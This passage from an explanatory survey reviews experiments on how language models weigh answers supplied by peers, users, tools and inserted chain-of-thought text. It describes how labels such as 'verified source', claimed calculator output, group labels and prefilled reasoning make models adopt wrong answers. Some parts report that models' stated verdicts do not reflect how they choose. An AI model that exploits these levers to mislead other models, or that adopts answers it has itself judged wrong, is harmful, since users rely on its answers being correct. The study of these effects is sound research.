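| Poor record to strong record | +0.56 | +0.88 | +1.91 |
| Member of the public to professor | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.79 |
| No description to professor with a poor record | −0.20 | −0.99 | −0.97 |

Track record mattered more than status in all three models. If a receiver were 50% confident in the answer of a peer with a poor record, giving the same peer a strong record would raise that confidence to 64% on Qwen, 71% on Llama and 87% on Gemma. All three also gave less weight to a professor with a poor record than to a peer with no description, which is reasonable, since an unknown peer might be reliable.

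The comparison is slightly uneven because "poor" is an explicit warning and "ordinary member of the public" is not. Batra and colleagues partly addressed this by measuring how much each description changed the model's internal state, rescaling the two changes to the same size, and checking their effects on the answer. Track record still had about four times the effect of status on Qwen, 14 times on Llama and 1.4 times on Gemma. Qwen's internal state distinguished professors from members of the public fairly well, so the smaller effect of status was not simply due to a failure to detect the titles.

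It is harder to tell whether the models gave track record enough weight, partly because the notes contained no percentages. If a strong record meant 80% accuracy and a poor one meant 50%, the difference would justify a shift of ln 4, or 1.39 logits, on a two-option question. Qwen and Llama shifted less than that, and Gemma shifted more. But the receiver could also read the peer's argument, and the more it can judge from the argument, the less the record should matter.

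The source's status had a much larger effect in Ni's experiment. Attributing the wrong note to a named professor of the subject, instead of "another participant", raised the error rate by about 10 points, or about 25 points when the note included a false argument. Attributing it to the session's organiser had almost the same effect. Combining the cues raised the error rate further. A hedged note from a participant, placed after the options, produced errors on 6.6% of questions. An assertive note from the organiser in the same place produced errors on 50%, and on 90% when it included a false argument and came before the question.

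Several differences could explain why a professor's title had little effect on Batra and colleagues' Qwen model but a large effect on Ni's. Batra and colleagues' notes told the receiver that the professor's record was unknown, which may have weakened the title. Ni tested a model three times as large and counted changed answers. A small shift in logits can change many answers if the model is close to switching. An organiser might also have the answer key, so deferring to one isn't foolish.

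Whether users claim expertise themselves or attribute it to someone else may also matter. Seo and colleagues found that accuracy changed by at most two points depending on whether users called themselves experts in the subject, experts in another subject or non-experts. But attributing a wrong answer to "an expert in this area" lowered accuracy by 16 points, the second-largest drop of any wording. Models seem to discount a person's own claim of expertise but not a report of someone else's, although both are equally easy to make up. The label "verified source" is just as easy to invent, and Kumar and Chopra (2026) found in *Authority Bias in Language Models* that it overturned 45 to 88% of correct answers in seven of eight models.

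Some experiments that appear to show models deferring to status don't isolate its effect. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues showed a model 150 chest X-rays of patients with a medical device, such as a tube or pacemaker, and asked whether a device was present. Alone, the model was right on 143. When two peers presented as senior radiologists gave the wrong reading, it adopted that reading on 92. The study didn't test the same two peers without titles, so their agreement with each other may explain most of the effect.

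### Experts, friends and other models

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, varied the source while keeping its answer the same. They gave four models 900 yes-or-no questions, split equally among reading comprehension, reasoning and moral judgement. A sentence in the prompt attributed a particular answer to one, three, five or nine sources, who were all friends, all domain experts or all other language models. The researchers randomly made that answer right half the time, so it gave no evidence of the correct answer, but the models could not know this.

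The next table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when nine sources had agreed on it.

| Questions | Nine experts | Nine language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

These figures include questions the models would have got wrong anyway. Without any advice, the models missed about 11% of the reading questions, so advice from nine language models misled them on only a few more. Nine friends had about the same effect as nine language models, so being human does not explain why the experts were persuasive.

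In a second experiment, a person and a language model gave opposite answers. The receivers seldom changed their minds, but when they did, they sided with the person in 81 to 95% of cases if that person was an expert, depending on the question set, and in only 28 to 40% if that person was a friend. Seo and colleagues' results also suggest that models give somewhat less weight to other models, since an answer from ChatGPT persuaded them less than the same answer from a friend, an expert or an article.

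Bajaj and Tiganj could measure the shift in logits for only one of the four models, Llama 3.3 70B. On reading questions where the sources were wrong, nine experts moved the model 7.97 logits towards their answer, nine language models 3.70 and nine friends 2.31. A shift of 8 logits is very large, but it could be rational. If each expert were right 70% of the time and their errors were independent, their agreement would justify a shift of 9 × 0.85, or about 7.6 logits. Nine language models would justify a smaller shift even if each were as accurate, because they probably share more mistakes. The shift towards the experts' answer is still questionable because the model took an unsupported sentence about nine experts at face value.

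### Group labels

A group label describes how the supplier is related to the receiver. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) adapted a classic experiment on people to test whether such labels affect models. They tested 12 open-weight models on nine sets of questions, with seven peers all giving the same wrong answer. Without labels, the models switched to the peers' answer 13.3% of the time. The rate rose to 16.7% when the peers were labelled as members of the receiver's group and fell to 7.6% when they were labelled as members of another group.

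Soffer and colleagues used three kinds of group. In the first, they arbitrarily assigned models and peers to "Group Blue" or "Group Green". In the second, peers were AI assistants or human participants. In the third, peers came from the receiver's own model family or from the GPT family.

| Type of group | Peers from the receiver's group | Peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue or green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
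| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Model family | 16.4% | 6.9% |

The colour labels had the largest effect, although they carried no information. Swapping blue and green gave nearly identical results, so the models were not responding to a particular colour. People show the same bias towards their own group, and theirs is stronger. In the human experiment, conformity rose from 32% to 58% when the majority belonged to the person's group and fell to 8% when it did not.

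Rejecting the other group looks like good judgement in Soffer and colleagues' experiment only because every majority was wrong. They did not test whether a receiver that discounted green peers for being green would also reject their right answers, though it presumably would. Receivers also showed a preference, which was not statistically significant, for their own model family, even though shared mistakes would be a reason to give that family less weight. A similar preference may arise without labels. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), more capable peers generally did more damage when they were wrong, but on several tasks, peers running a larger Qwen2.5 model misled a small Qwen2.5 model more than peers running GPT-4o did.

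Group labels also changed the effect of a peer who gave the right answer. When a majority from the receiver's own group was wrong and one peer from the other group was right, the receiver followed the majority 21.4% of the time, more often than when no peer disagreed with the majority. In the original experiments on people, a single peer who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%.

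Soffer and colleagues' models trusted AI peers over ordinary human participants, while Bajaj and Tiganj's trusted human experts over AI, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. An expert label is a claim about competence and should mean the same thing to every receiver, but the effect of a group label depends on the receiver's own group. For example, "Group Blue" makes a peer more persuasive to a blue model and less persuasive to a green one.

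Soffer and colleagues found that the two kinds of label have separate effects. Models adopted the wrong answer 19.6% of the time when peers were described as safety-aligned, compared with 6.2% when peers were described as not safety-aligned. When the receiver was also given one of these descriptions, it still favoured peers that had the same one. A model's safety alignment is poor evidence that it is right about a physics question, so even a credential that sounds relevant can mislead a receiver.

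Reasoning reduced the bias. When the models worked through each question before answering, they followed unlabelled peers 6.7% of the time, peers from their own group 8.1% and peers from the other group 5.6%. The remaining differences were mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

### Text labelled as the receiver's own

The narrowest source label identifies the receiver itself. Batra and colleagues' debate prompts label each previous response as the receiver's own or a peer's. The researchers swapped the response in the receiver's slot with one from a peer that disagreed, without changing the wording of either. They also varied whether the receiver's slot came before or after the peers' slots, to separate the effect of the label from that of position.

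The models shifted towards whichever response was labelled as their own, by 0.75 logits for Qwen, 1.09 for Llama and 1.30 for Gemma. Changing a response's position in the prompt shifted them by at most about 0.03 logits. If a model were otherwise evenly split between two answers, the label alone would raise its confidence in the answer labelled as its own to between 68% and 79%.

This label deserved almost no weight, because all the debaters were copies of the same model and so equally accurate on average. The result is consistent with the attachment to visible answers that Kumaran et al. and Sanz-Guerrero et al. found. It also shows that the attachment persists when both responses contain a full argument, as they usually did here.

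Ni's results complicate this. On questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time, Ni showed the model its own earlier correct working before showing it a wrong note. This reduced the effect of a bare wrong note by about 22 points, and of a note with a false argument by about 16 points, whether the working appeared as the model's own turn or as another participant's solution. Ni could not rule out a five-point difference between the two labels, but most of the protection clearly came from having the working in the context.

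The experiments may be measuring different things. Batra and colleagues moved the label from one response to the other, which made the label as influential as possible. Ni added a response that would otherwise have been missing, so its content had more to contribute. A developer who wants a receiver to keep considering its earlier answer should therefore probably include the reasoning behind it. Calling that reasoning "yours" may further sway the receiver toward the answer, whether or not it is accurate.

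### Advisers with something to gain

An adviser's motives matter because they affect how often the adviser would say the same thing if it were false. A salesperson's recommendation is no evidence that a product is good if the salesperson would recommend it either way.

In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) first tested whether models consider a source's motives. Two copies of a model estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in a picture. The second copy was then shown a number from the first and told that it was either deliberate advice or an answer the second copy had secretly seen. An adviser can slant its advice, but has no reason to slant an answer it thinks nobody will see.

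GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both moved further towards answers they had "spied" than towards advice, and further when the two players shared a reward than when they competed for it. People show a similar pattern, giving an average weight of 0.34 to advice and 0.37 to spied answers. When the models reasoned before answering, they moved further in every condition, even when they had grounds to doubt the adviser. In three of four cases, they covered more than 60% of the distance to the other answer.

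The second experiment compared models with a rational listener. Wu and colleagues assumed that an adviser tries to maximise

λ*R*_L + (1 − λ)*R*_S

where *R*_L is the listener's benefit, *R*_S is the adviser's own, and λ runs from 0 for a selfish adviser to 1 for an altruistic one. A rational listener works backwards from a recommendation to how good the option must be for this adviser to have recommended it. If λ is low and the commission is high, the recommendation reveals little.

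Each model rated how well-meaning various advisers were, how attractive their incentives were, and how good the options they recommended in finance, property and medicine were. The option ratings from four large models without built-in reasoning correlated with the rational listener's at 0.79 to 0.91. The correlation was about 0.7 for OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. A model with a high correlation discounted the more suspect advisers more, but may not have discounted them enough.

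This ability largely disappeared with real advertising. Wu and colleagues gave three of the models transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed, and no correlation reached 0.2. Telling the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the highest correlation to 0.31. Longer transcripts produced weaker correlations, perhaps because other details distracted the models from the motive. Some of the drop may also have occurred because every segment was a paid promotion, so the incentives probably varied less than in the invented scenarios.

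*Persuaded, Not Informed* (2026), a later study, suggests the problem persists in workplace tasks. It examined models that answer questions about a company's sales, such as whether a quote follows company policy. In 31 cases, a salesperson in the transcript falsely claimed that something was acceptable. A model reasoning through the question in its own way caught two of these claims. Giving it the company's records did not solve the problem, but it caught 28 under a procedure that changed its task.

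Models may miss an adviser's bad motive because they do not stop to evaluate the advice. In *Under the Influence* (2026), agents rated an adviser's proposed actions from −1 (would defeat the task) to 1 (would best advance it). Malicious advice averaged −0.47 and well-meant advice 0.54. Yet malicious advisers could mislead the same kinds of agents when the agents had to act without rating the advice first.

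## Recognising a wrong answer and adopting it anyway

A receiver that can recognise a wrong answer does not always reject it. Models often give answers that they say are incorrect when asked directly, even when the supplier offers no argument that could have misled them.

### Producing, checking and using an answer

In the earlier example, a calculator reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15. Working out the right answer, 127, on its own and judging that 137 is wrong are separate abilities for the receiving model. It can have both and still answer 137 if it doesn't base its answer on that judgement.

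Researchers have studied the gap between producing and judging answers since at least 2023, when *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) measured it by having a model answer a question and then asking it whether its answer was correct. *The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) gives a case in which GPT-4 answers correctly and then misjudges the same answer, although judging looks like the easier task. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) defines a consistent model as one that produces only answers it would also accept as valid. Training models only to generate solutions did not produce this consistency in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), where the models became little better at verifying solutions and some became worse.

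Kawada and Kellis also measure, separately, whether a model uses an answer it is given. In three separate prompts, the model solves a problem alone, judges a proposed answer to it, and solves it after a user or a tool has supplied that same answer. They tested twelve open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, in more than ten million trials across eight subject areas. Nine of the models did the arithmetic. The user or tool gave answers without reasoning, the model saw no earlier answer of its own, and on the arithmetic it had to reply with only a number.

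A model can catch some wrong answers without doing the full calculation. The last digit of a sum or product depends only on the last digits of its inputs, so 4 × 28 + 15 must end in 7, which rules out 138 but not 137. Exact division has no such shortcut, since 12 ÷ 6 is 2 and 42 ÷ 6 is 7. Llama-3.1-8B adopted values ten above the truth 63% of the time and values eleven above it 36% of the time. A last-digit check could explain this gap, but so could the higher probability that models give to values with the right last digit before anyone proposes them. Among values that a model had rated equally likely beforehand, the two Gemma models and Qwen3-14B still clearly preferred those with the right last digit, while the Llama models hardly did.

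### How a prior and a proposal combine

Kawada and Kellis propose a law for how a supplied answer changes a receiver's probabilities. Write *q*(*y*) for the probability of answer *y* before any evidence arrives and *p*(*y*) for its probability afterwards. Then

*p*(*y*) ∝ *q*(*y*)^*w* × *b*(*y*)

The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side is rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The power *w* sets how much the receiver's own prior counts. The boost *b*(*y*) applies to the answer the supplier proposes and equals 1 for every other answer. The receiver's final log-odds for the proposed answer over another are *w* times the original log-odds, plus ln *b*.

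A Bayesian receiver has a power of exactly 1. Its boost is

*b* = *r* / [(1 − *r*) × *s*]

where *r* is the supplier's accuracy and *s* is the share of its mistakes on this question that would take this particular form. With only two possible answers, *s* is 1 and the boost is the same as in the simple Bayesian benchmark. Suppose instead that many answers are possible and the calculator is right nine times in ten. If half of its mistakes on this sum would be 137, its report of 137 should multiply the odds on 137 against 127 by 18. If only one mistake in a hundred would be 137, the same report should multiply them by 900. A report deserves less weight when it matches a mistake the supplier often makes.

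A power below 1 weakens the receiver's initial preference. For example, a receiver might give 127 a probability of 75% and 137 a probability of 25%, and the supplier's report of 137 might deserve a boost of 2, which halves the odds on 127. With a power of 1, those odds fall from 3 to 1.5, so the receiver is 60% confident in 127 and keeps it. With a power of 0.4, the initial odds count as only 3^0.4, or 1.55. The same boost lowers them to 0.78, or 44% confidence in 127, and the receiver switches to 137 because it gave its initial preference too little weight.

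On arithmetic, all nine models had powers between 0.20 and 0.65. The power also depended on whether the prompt presented the answer in a sentence from the user, such as a remark about what a calculator had shown, or as the result of the model's own tool call.

| Model | Power, user's sentence | Power, tool result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.85 | 0.44 |
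| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.44 | 0.33 |

When a tool reported a value, how strongly Gemma-4-E4B had favoured the right answer over that value made no difference. Models also boosted a value more when it came from a tool (typically 16 to 36 logits, depending on the model) than when it came from a user's sentence (7 to 27). Even a tool that was right 99.9% of the time and spread its mistakes evenly over a thousand values would justify a boost of only about 14 logits.

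These boosts probably exaggerate the problem. A model's raw probabilities tend to be too extreme, as Kumaran and colleagues found with Gemma 3, and that inflates every shift measured in logits. Extreme probabilities alone don't explain the low powers, because they stretch the preferences before and after the evidence alike. Measurement error is a more serious worry, because the probability of a string of digits is a noisy measure of what a model believes. Such noise pulls an estimated power towards zero, so the true powers may be higher than those in the table. But the same noise affects both columns, so it can't explain why every model relied less on its prior when a tool had supplied the answer.

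In all nine models, presenting a wrong value as a tool result made the model more likely to adopt it, and the tool's name made little difference. The models also adopted a wrong value more often when the user reported it as a calculator's output than when the user stated it as a belief, by a median of about 18 percentage points. Anyone who controls the text can gain this extra influence by claiming that a calculator produced the value. But the preference for tools reversed in Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B when Kawada and Kellis added word problems, linear equations and logic puzzles to the analysis.

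The law also predicts the effect of a second message. If each message raises the prior to the power 0.4, two messages raise it to the power 0.16, so the receiver's original view fades and later messages count for more. Experiments with two messages on arithmetic broadly matched this prediction. The later message had more influence, and a second message that agreed with the first added less than the first had. Exact repetition added much less than the law predicts. One tool report of a wrong value moved Llama-3.1-8B by 15.5 logits, and eight copies moved it by 14.9.

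The law describes the full set of possible answers only approximately. Proposing 137 also raised the probability of other values, sometimes including the correct one, and the proposed value received only 31 to 60% of the total increase.

### Errors the receiver would have made itself

The law implies that a wrong answer is more persuasive if the receiver already finds it likely. To test this, Kawada and Kellis sampled 48 unaided answers to each problem from each model and found the model's most common mistake. They then compared how the model responded when they proposed that mistake and when they proposed other wrong values. These other values were about as far from the correct answer, had the same last-digit relation to it, and had not appeared among the samples.

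Gemma-4-31B adopted its own usual mistake 65% of the time and matched errors 6% of the time. It was otherwise the best of the nine models at rejecting wrong answers. This comparison covers only 182 problems because the model rarely made the same mistake consistently. Both 70-billion-parameter Llama models adopted their own usual mistakes 99% of the time and matched errors about 65% of the time. The small Qwen models showed little difference between the two kinds of error because they adopted nearly everything.

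Some of this is rational. Any receiver should need less evidence to accept an answer it already rates as likely, and on most of these problems the models assigned a higher probability to their usual mistake than to the truth before anyone proposed it. A power below 1 even weakens the effect. But if the supplier is prone to the same mistakes, its report of 137 is weaker evidence and deserves a smaller boost. A receiver given only the supplier's overall accuracy cannot detect this.

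A supplier's error rate is therefore a poor guide to the harm it does. Suppose two suppliers each give wrong answers to 100 of 1,000 problems. Gemma-4-31B will repeat about 6 of the first supplier's wrong answers if they are mistakes it would not have made itself, and about 65 of the second's if they are mistakes it usually makes.

Asking the receiver to check the answer first gives less protection than it seems to, because mistakes it shares with the other model are harder for it to catch. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this on questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from six models, including itself, without being told which model wrote them. Judges were more likely to accept their own wrong answers, even after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were.

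### When a wrong answer helps

A wrong answer can still help if it is close to the right one. On arithmetic problems that the models almost never solved alone, a suggestion that was one too high raised the share of correct answers from 0.4% to 15.6%. If the total is 127, a suggestion of 128 shows roughly where it lies, which is useful to a solver who has no idea. Proposing a value also makes models more likely to answer with neighbouring values, which would produce this effect.

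On problems the models usually solved, the same kind of suggestion cut accuracy from 76% to 22% at one level of difficulty and from 100% to 41% at another. In eight of the nine models, suggestions switched from helping to harming at a single point, where the model solved between 16% and 47% of its unaided attempts.

Whether a supplier is worth consulting therefore depends on the question as well as the supplier. Let *g* be the receiver's accuracy alone, *c* its accuracy after a correct suggestion and *e* its accuracy after a wrong one. Consulting the supplier pays if its accuracy exceeds

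(*g* − *e*) / (*c* − *e*)

provided that correct suggestions lead to better results than wrong ones. Suppose a receiver is right half the time alone, 90% of the time after a correct suggestion and 20% of the time after a wrong one. The supplier then has to be right more than 43% of the time. On an easier question, the three figures might be 90%, 95% and 40%, and the threshold rises to 91%. A supplier that is right 80% of the time would help with the first question and harm with the second.

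A receiver that weighed evidence properly would never lose accuracy on average by consulting a supplier it understood, since it could always keep its own answer. The losses therefore suggest a fault in its weighting or its prior. With a supplier that was right 80% of the time and off by one the rest of the time, Gemma-4-31B lost up to 26 percentage points on the problems where the advice hurt most. Still, on problems of middling difficulty, every model did better by always consulting that supplier than by never consulting it. Always consulting fell short of the ideal policy by at most about 10 points, compared with 18 to 35 for never consulting.

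### Adopting answers after rejecting them

Arithmetic is a poor test of whether models use their own checks, because checking a sum takes about as much work as doing it. Kawada and Kellis therefore turned to logic puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. Each puzzle has 8 to 14 true-or-false variables and a list of clauses that must all hold. One clause might require that x1 is false, x4 is false or x8 is true. An assignment that makes x1 and x4 true and x8 false breaks this clause, which is enough to reject the whole assignment.

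When the models could write out their working, eleven of the twelve rejected at least 90% of the invalid assignments, and Llama-3.1-8B rejected 73%. When a user or tool supplied the same assignments as solutions, the models adopted 93 to 100% of those they had rejected, including all of them for Qwen3-32B, which had rejected every invalid assignment.

The result is less damning than it sounds, because much of the gap could come from whether the models worked through the clauses before answering. The checking prompt told them to test every clause and let them show their working, whereas the final answer had to be an assignment and nothing else. When the models had to judge a whole assignment in one word, ten of the twelve did no better than chance at telling valid from invalid. The final-answer format also gave them no way to say that they had found no solution. Ministral-3B solved only 2.6%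 of the puzzles alone, so if it had rejected the supplied assignment, it would usually have had to give another wrong one.

Other tasks in the study help to separate these explanations. In the physics and biology problems, the models could work for up to 4,096 tokens before answering, but ten of the twelve typically used 33 or fewer, so lack of room did not stop them from checking. Gemma-4-31B did use the space. On electrical circuits, it adopted 93% of wrong answers when it had to answer at once, 45% when its working was short and 21% when its working was long. Yet in 54 of the 196 circuit problems on which it still adopted the wrong answer, its own working contained every correct value.

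Models also make better use of their checks on some tasks than on others. In one biology task, the model writes the opposite strand of a short DNA sequence, which it can check letter by letter. Gemma-4-31B adopted only about 10% of the wrong answers it had rejected on this task. In a genetics task, the model assigns a pair of gene variants to each member of a family, consistent with the rules of inheritance. The next table compares the genetics task with the logic puzzles. Checking accuracy is the average of the shares of valid and invalid answers judged correctly, so guessing scores 50%.

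| Model | Logic puzzles: adopted after rejecting | Family trees: checking accuracy | Family trees: adopted after rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 97% | 100% | 18% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 85% | 19% |
| Ministral-14B | 93% | 84% | 31% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 86% | 66% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 78% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 58% | 98% |

Gemma-4-31B replaced 80% of the family trees it had rejected with valid ones, although it solved only 16% of these problems from scratch. Correcting one relative in a nearly valid tree may be easier than building the whole tree, whereas changing one variable in a logic puzzle often breaks another clause. Models may be more likely to act on a rejection when they have a better answer. But this doesn't explain why Qwen3-32B, which checked family trees about as well as Llama-3.3-70B, adopted more than three times as many of the ones it had rejected.

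Because Kawada and Kellis asked for the verdict and the answer in separate prompts, a model might not have formed the verdict while answering. *CausalT5k* (2026) looks for both in a single response. Its questions contain traps, such as a claim that one thing causes another when a third factor could explain both. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, named the flaw in 77 to 91% of cases, but in roughly half of all cases the final answer did not follow from the diagnosis. Naming a possible flaw is easier than judging that it is fatal, so some of these models may have mentioned a standard objection without giving it much credence.

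In newer models, noticing a conflict is more closely linked to resisting the wrong answer. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026), five models including GPT-5.4 read passages that contradicted what they had learned in training. They adopted the passage's answer most of the time on all but one set of questions, but a model was much more likely to keep its own answer when it pointed out the conflict. This doesn't prove that noticing the conflict caused the resistance, since a model that is sure of its answer would be more likely both to point out the conflict and to keep its answer. The Gemini and Qwen models still quite often pointed out the conflict and adopted the passage's answer anyway.

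### Verdicts inside the model

These results would make sense if a model could contain information about whether an answer is right without it affecting what the model writes. Kawada and Kellis tested this by intervening in the computation. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers called the model's internal state. If a pattern in those numbers distinguishes values with the right last digit from values with the wrong one, researchers can add more of that pattern and see whether the answer changes.

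The pattern was present in both of the models compared most closely. A simple classifier applied to the internal state scored 0.84 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.75 on Gemma-4-E4B, against about 0.47 when the labels were shuffled. Strengthening the pattern raised the share of wrong values that Gemma adopted from 37% to 53%, while a random pattern of the same size had almost no effect. In Llama, where the pattern was easier to detect, strengthening it changed nothing. Llama seems to encode whether the last digit fits without using that information. The test covers only this cue, and a model may evaluate an answer in other ways.

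*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a similar gap for questions about people or things that don't exist. A Gemma model's internal state separated real from fake names perfectly, yet the model usually made up an answer when asked about a fake one. In all four models tested, the pattern that detected fakes was almost unrelated to the pattern that produced a refusal. That finding is weak evidence by itself, because it also held for the Llama model, which still refused questions about fake names and answered those about real ones. Some signal about the fakes must have reached Llama's answer by a route the researchers had not measured.

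In another experiment, Kawada and Kellis examined what a model says about an answer. They used a method called the J-lens to split the model's internal state into a part linked to words it is disposed to write and a remainder. On 60 arithmetic problems, Llama-3.1-8B adopted the wrong value 28 times. They then replaced each part of its state with the corresponding part from runs in which it had not adopted the value. Replacing the part linked to words left the count at 28, while replacing the remainder reduced it to zero. In Qwen3-8B, replacing the part linked to words left the count at 25, and replacing the remainder reduced it to 15.

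The model's stated verdicts did not control its answers either. Before answering, Llama called the wrong value correct on 58 of the 60 problems, whether or not the researchers had altered its state. When they asked again after it had answered, its verdicts had changed to fit its answers, and it called the value correct on 29 problems in the ordinary runs and on none in the altered ones. Llama's first verdicts were nearly all wrong, so it was not ignoring a sound rejection. The results do suggest that asking a model why it gave an answer, or whether it stands by it, may reveal little about how it chose. The clean split between the two parts of the state also depends on the method, since both parts affected the answer when the researchers divided the state differently.

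Further interventions show how a supplied value affects the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, its influence passes from its position in the prompt to the position where the model writes its answer about four-fifths of the way through the layers. Blocking Llama's later layers from reading the value undid about 60% of its effect, so the model still retained its original preference. Llama was also not just copying a number it had seen. It gave the supplied number as its answer in 86% of cases, but in only 33% when the same number appeared in the same position and belonged to an unrelated problem. This makes it less likely that models defer merely because an answer is visible, though Qwen3-8B did not show the same pattern.

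### Silent beliefs and written answers

Models cling to an answer they can see they gave, but rely too little on their priors when they have no earlier answer to look at. Kawada and Kellis's receivers had never written an answer down, so their prior existed only as probabilities. This matches the condition in which Kumaran and colleagues hid Gemma 3's first answer, where the model also changed its answer far too easily.

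When a receiver can see its own first answer, that answer can enter the law as a separate message with its own boost. The receiver in the earlier example gives 127 a probability of 75%, has a power of 0.4, and doubles the odds on 137 when a supplier proposes it. Its confidence in 127 fell to 44%. If seeing its own earlier 127 in the context doubles the odds on 127, the two boosts cancel and its confidence ends at 61%, close to the 60% that Bayes' rule requires. The receiver has discounted its belief and then counted it a second time because it was written down, and the two mistakes happen to nearly offset each other.

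Kawada and Kellis did not test this extension of the law, but it fits what Kumaran and colleagues found in Gemma 3 27B, where two large errors nearly cancelled out. It could also explain why GPT-4o usually gave up its answer even when that answer was visible, if the boost it gives its own words is too small to make up for the rest.

Models also easily give up beliefs they haven't written down when they see other kinds of evidence. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models proposed batches of candidates, saw data and revised their beliefs. The first revision was the largest and seems to have replaced most of what the models had believed, while later ones were better calibrated. This pattern rules out the explanation that the models were too attached to their priors to learn from the data.

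Kawada and Kellis's suppliers gave only values, so it is less clear how far the law applies to suppliers that give reasons. A rationale could make a wrong answer easier to reject by exposing a false step that the receiver can redo, such as 4 × 28 = 122. It could also increase the boost, as plausible arguments did in Hao and colleagues' experiments, without making the receiver more likely to act on what it finds.

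*Who Flips?* (2026) asked seven models to write an argument for a wrong answer, then tested whether such arguments changed the models' answers. The models refused to write the argument about as often on questions they had got wrong as on questions they had got right, with a difference of no more than about six percentage points. Refusing to write a false argument also did not reliably predict resisting one later.

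## Reasoning inserted into the receiver's own chain of thought

Many current models write a *chain of thought*, a passage of reasoning before the final answer. A developer can write part of that passage and have the model continue from there. If the problem is 4 × 28 + 15, a teammate's message might contain the incorrect line "4 × 28 is 122". The developer could instead put the same line in the receiver's chain of thought, just after the receiver restates the problem, and the receiver might simply add 15 and answer 137.

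### Text without a label

Text inserted into the receiver's chain of thought is in a position that implies the receiver wrote it. It also lacks the label that a message can carry, such as "a teammate's reasoning", which gives the receiver a reason to check it. Models favour whatever a prompt labels as their own, so a mistake should be harder to reject in the chain of thought than in a labelled message.

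*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) supports this expectation. Models often correct an error that comes from a user but fail to correct the same error in their own output. The rate of this failure was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports an average of 64.5% across fourteen open models. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut that average by 89.3%, so the models could usually find the mistake when prompted to look.

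Models can respond differently to text they did not write, even when it appears in their own turn of the conversation. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had five models read their own answers and one another's, always placed in the reading model's turn. Each model was more certain about the next token when reading its own text than when reading any other model's. The effect was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. Some frontier models can sometimes tell that inserted text is not theirs, but in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that noticing such text and resisting it are partly separate abilities.

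Developers have practical reasons to mix models' reasoning in this way. In *Reasoning Relay* (2025), one model finishes a mathematical solution that another started. A large model could also do the hard steps of a problem and leave the arithmetic to a cheaper one. Developers can also store the reasoning from old problems and reuse it on new ones, in the chain of thought or in the prompt as a worked example.

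### Recovering from a wrong turn

In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) tested whether 15 open-weight models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, could recover from misleading reasoning. They used 200 mathematics questions that every model had answered correctly in all eight attempts. They cut off each model's reasoning at one of five points, from the start to 80% of the way through, and added "Wait. Let me think". Then they pasted in the first fifth of the same model's reasoning about a different question and let the model continue.

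Reasoning about a different question deserves no weight because it is not evidence about the current one. Yet with such reasoning inserted, the models answered only 74.9% of the questions correctly on average, down from 100%. They scored 59.1% on a similar coding test. The table shows six of the models' mathematics scores in percent. For the last column, the researchers kept the first paragraph of the model's own reasoning and placed the distraction after it.

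| Model | Benchmark average | Recovery, all positions | Recovery, distraction at start | Same, first paragraph kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 54.1 | 81.4 | 65.5 | 95.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9 | 98.4 | 97.0 | 100.0 |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3 | 29.3 | 18.0 | 58.0 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 72.3 | 69.8 | 21.0 | 74.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0 | 71.8 | 32.5 | 75.0 |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6 | 33.4 | 16.5 | 55.0 |

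Benchmark strength did not predict recovery. AM-Thinking-32B had the best benchmark average of the 15 models and the second-worst recovery, while the far smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered almost every time. Across all the reported scores, the correlation between benchmark strength and recovery is about −0.2 for mathematics and −0.4 for coding. With so few models, neither correlation is clearly different from zero.

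Models usually begin by restating the question. This adds no information, because the question is already in the prompt, but keeping the restatement helped all 15 models when the distraction came right after it. Li and Goyal suggest that the restatement anchors the reasoning that follows. Without it, the chain of thought begins as if the model had received a different question.

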